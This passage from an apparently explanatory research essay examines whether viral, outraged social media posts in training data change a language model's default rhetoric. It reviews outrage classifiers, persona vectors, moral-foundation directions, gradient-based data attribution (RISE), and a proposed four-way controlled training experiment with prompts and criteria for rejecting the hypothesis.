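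The way the test set was built probably explains this. An earlier detector had flagged about half of the non-ragebait posts available for it as likely ragebait, and GPT had then rejected that label. These posts were much harder to classify than an ordinary post about lunch or a football match. Researchers who want to test an assistant should therefore measure error rates on that assistant's replies to the same kinds of prompt.

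The correction formula can't recover missed cases when the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that found no defects in a batch of conversations where people had confirmed 23. The observed rate was zero, so the corrected rate was zero or below. If a judge finds no outrage in the outputs of either of two models, people need to check those outputs themselves before concluding that the models don't differ.

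### Measuring traits inside a model

Some changes may be visible inside a model before they are common in its replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To compute a persona vector, researchers have the model answer the same questions in two ways, once displaying a trait and once avoiding it. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract:

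v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result is a direction v in activation space. The score of a new text is the projection of its activation h onto v, s = v · h / |v|, which is higher when h lies further toward the trait.

Researchers can use the same score to screen training text by running each example through the model before training and setting aside those that score high. If the example is an answer to a prompt, they can subtract the score of the model's own answer, because some prompts draw anger from anyone who responds. The difference indicates how far training on the example would shift the model's behavior. A post has no prompt, so the closest equivalent is to compare its score with that of a calm post on the same subject.

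The differences between the two sets of answers determine what the vector measures. If the outraged answers are about politics and the calm ones are about cooking, the vector will mostly represent politics. A vector for outrage needs pairs of answers that describe the same event and reach the same verdict, one indignantly and one calmly. Researchers should also test it on sad answers, because if those score as high as outraged ones, the vector represents negative emotion in general.

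A vector may also fail to control the behavior it was derived from, as Chang and colleagues found with a persuasion vector built from 36 pairs of examples. They did not test whether it could still recognize persuasive text. Before using a vector to monitor training, researchers would have to show that its score predicts human labels of the trained model's writing.

#### Moral foundations in activations

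Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used the same subtraction to study how 14 models represent moral concerns. The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and included base models and versions trained to follow instructions. For each moral foundation, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of short scenarios in which someone violates it. They then subtracted the average activation for scenarios about other foundations or about breaches of ordinary social convention. The comparison with social convention helps separate moral wrongs from behavior that is merely odd or rude.

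The researchers checked the directions on natural text by running Reddit posts through the models and projecting the activations onto each direction. Posts that people had labeled with a moral foundation tended to score differently from other posts on the matching direction. The researchers also broke the directions down into smaller features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few recognizable parts. Adding the directions or the smaller features to a model's activations shifted its moral judgements in predictable ways, so the directions have some causal role.

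Yu and colleagues conclude that this moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively changes it, so their method could help identify the training stage at which viral text has an effect. But a model needs to represent cruelty to process a news story about it, and a stronger representation doesn't mean that the model produces moralizing text. Measurements taken while the model answers neutral questions would be more informative than those taken while it reads moral scenarios.

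### Linking behavior to training documents

Data attribution tries to identify the training documents responsible for a particular output. One common approach uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change its loss on a text. The estimated influence of training document x on output y is

influence(x, y) = gradient of loss on x · gradient of loss on y

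If the gradients for x and y point in similar directions, a training step on x also makes y more likely. The calculation is very demanding for large models. Storing the full gradients of 10,000 documents for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 140 terabytes.

RISE, the method in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, saves space by using only the model's last layer, which turns its activations into predictions of the next token. The gradient there is the product of two things the model has already computed: its final activation, h, and its prediction error, r, which is the predicted probability of every token minus 1 for the token that actually came next. For a single token in each text, the influence becomes

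influence(x, y) = (r of x · r of y) × (h of x · h of y)

Two texts get a high score if the model makes similar mistakes on them in similar contexts. RISE also has a version of r that treats words with related meanings as similar. It compresses all these numbers before storing them.

The researchers tested RISE on data from the "brain rot" experiment. They mixed 5,000 control texts with 45,000 junk texts and used a 32-billion-parameter model to rank them all by their estimated influence on 200 examples of control text. The table shows how many of the top 5,000 were control texts.

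| Method of selection | Control texts among the 5,000 selected |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% |
| Similarity of meaning | 54.0% |
| Matching words | 63.8% |
| TrackStar (an earlier gradient method) | 65.1% |
| RISE | 87.6% |

They then trained a small model on each selection. The one trained on RISE's selection predicted control text best and scored 4.1% on a long-document test, compared with 2.5% for the one trained on TrackStar's and 2.1% for the untrained model. These long-document scores are all too low for the improvement to have much practical meaning. On hard science questions, the model trained on RISE's selection scored 26.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.9% and the 28.3% from random selection.

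RISE can evidently separate the two kinds of text. But they differ in length and format as well as popularity, so the test doesn't show that RISE can detect virality. The researchers also did not measure outrage or any other aspect of rhetoric. In a separate set of retrieval tests on the same kinds of text, an older method called RapidIn did slightly better than RISE when both were used with a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

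Researchers could use attribution to estimate which training documents most influenced a model's indignant answer to a neutral question about airlines. Those documents might simply be about airlines, so researchers could subtract each document's influence on a calm answer to the same question, which would remove much of the effect of the topic. If the documents with the most remaining influence were mostly viral posts, that would be a reason to suspect them. To test this, researchers would have to retrain the model without those posts and see whether the indignation disappeared.

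### A decisive experiment

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on four sets of posts: popular and outraged, popular and calm, ignored and outraged, and ignored and calm. Comparing the models trained on popular posts with those trained on ignored posts would show the effect of popularity, and comparing the models trained on outraged posts with those trained on calm posts would show the effect of outrage. The design would also reveal an interaction, for example if outraged posts affected a model only when they were popular, perhaps because popular outraged posts are better written.

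The four sets need to match in length, topic, date and author reach. Length matters because short posts changed models' behavior in the "brain rot" experiment whether or not the posts were popular. Political posts contain more outrage than recipes do, and a single scandal can fill one month with angry posts. Authors with millions of followers get more shares for anything they write, so it is best to compare posts by the same author or by authors with similar followings. The sets should also have the same number of posts and the same total number of tokens.

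People should check the outrage labels before training begins. Suppose that 10% of the available posts are outraged and that researchers sort them with the classifier from the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Only 64% of the posts in the "outraged" sets would really be outraged. This would make the outraged and calm sets more alike and shrink any effect on the models.

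#### Popularity with its usual mix of outrage

Comparing the four sets is not enough to answer the whole question. The main reason to expect viral text to change a model's rhetoric is that it contains more outrage, and matching the popular and ignored posts for outrage removes that difference. The experiment therefore also needs to compare viral posts with randomly chosen posts, without matching them for outrage.

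Researchers can then check the two parts against each other. Suppose a model trained on outraged posts gives indignant answers 4 percentage points more often than one trained on calm posts, and 12% of viral posts are outraged compared with 8% of random ones. If the effect is proportional to the share of outraged posts, the extra outrage in viral posts should raise the rate of indignant answers by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 percentage points. A much larger difference between models trained on viral and random posts would mean that something else about viral posts mattered.

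#### Dose, timing and repetition

Social media posts should be part of a normal pretraining mix of web pages, books and code. One version would keep posts at 5% of the mix and make none, a tenth, half or all of them viral. Holding the total fixed means that the amount of social media text cannot explain differences between the models. If viral text causes the shift in rhetoric, the shift should generally grow with the share of posts that are viral.

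Finding enough posts could be difficult. For a small model trained on 20 billion tokens, 5% is a billion tokens, or about 33 million posts of 30 tokens each. Close matching would discard many candidates, so the four matched sets might have to be smaller than the viral and random ones.

Each version also needs several training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its data. Ten thousand replies from one model give a precise measurement of that model, but they don't show how much the result would change in another run. If the rate of indignant answers varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, researchers would need about 16 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Eight runs for each of the four sets, or 32 in total, would let them compare 16 popular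 runs with 16 ignored ones, and 16 outraged runs with 16 calm ones. Training that many models is practical only if they are small.

Every model should then go through the same post-training, with the same examples in the same order. Researchers would test each model before and after post-training. Both times, they would present the prompts as part of a document, such as an interview. After post-training, they would also present the prompts in an ordinary chat.

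#### Prompts

Different prompts are necessary to separate a model's default style from its abilities.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | How do airlines choose who leaves an overbooked flight? | More outrage or moral advice is a change in default style |
| Summary | Summarize this study of nurses who nap | Broader or more certain claims than the study's are overstatement |
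| Moral dilemma | Should I report a colleague who inflated an expense claim? | The user asked for a judgement, so only a harsher or angrier one counts |
| Explicit request | Write a furious post about an overbooked flight | A more convincing post is a gain in capability |

Neutral questions are the most important test of the hypothesis. Some prompts should come from users who are already angry, because a model may have learned to express outrage only when the user is likely to approve. The prompts should also cover subjects missing from the training posts, to show whether the style spreads beyond the training topics.

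#### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Researchers should decide before training how large an effect would matter, for example half a percentage point in the rate of indignant answers to neutral questions. With that threshold, the hypothesis would fail for assistants trained this way if, after post-training and at realistic doses, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the viral and random groups lay between −0.5 and 0.5 points. A statistically non-significant difference alone would not be enough. With 16 runs per group and the same variation between runs, the interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within those limits. With 64 runs per group, it would extend about 0.35 points.

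Other results would rule out narrower versions of the hypothesis. If outraged posts that got little attention changed the model as much as popular ones did, popularity would matter only by bringing outrage into the training data. If the difference appeared in the base models but disappeared after post-training, viral text would affect what models learn but not how these assistants behave. If the models trained on viral text were better at writing furious posts on request but answered neutral questions as calmly as the others, they would have gained a skill without changing their default style.
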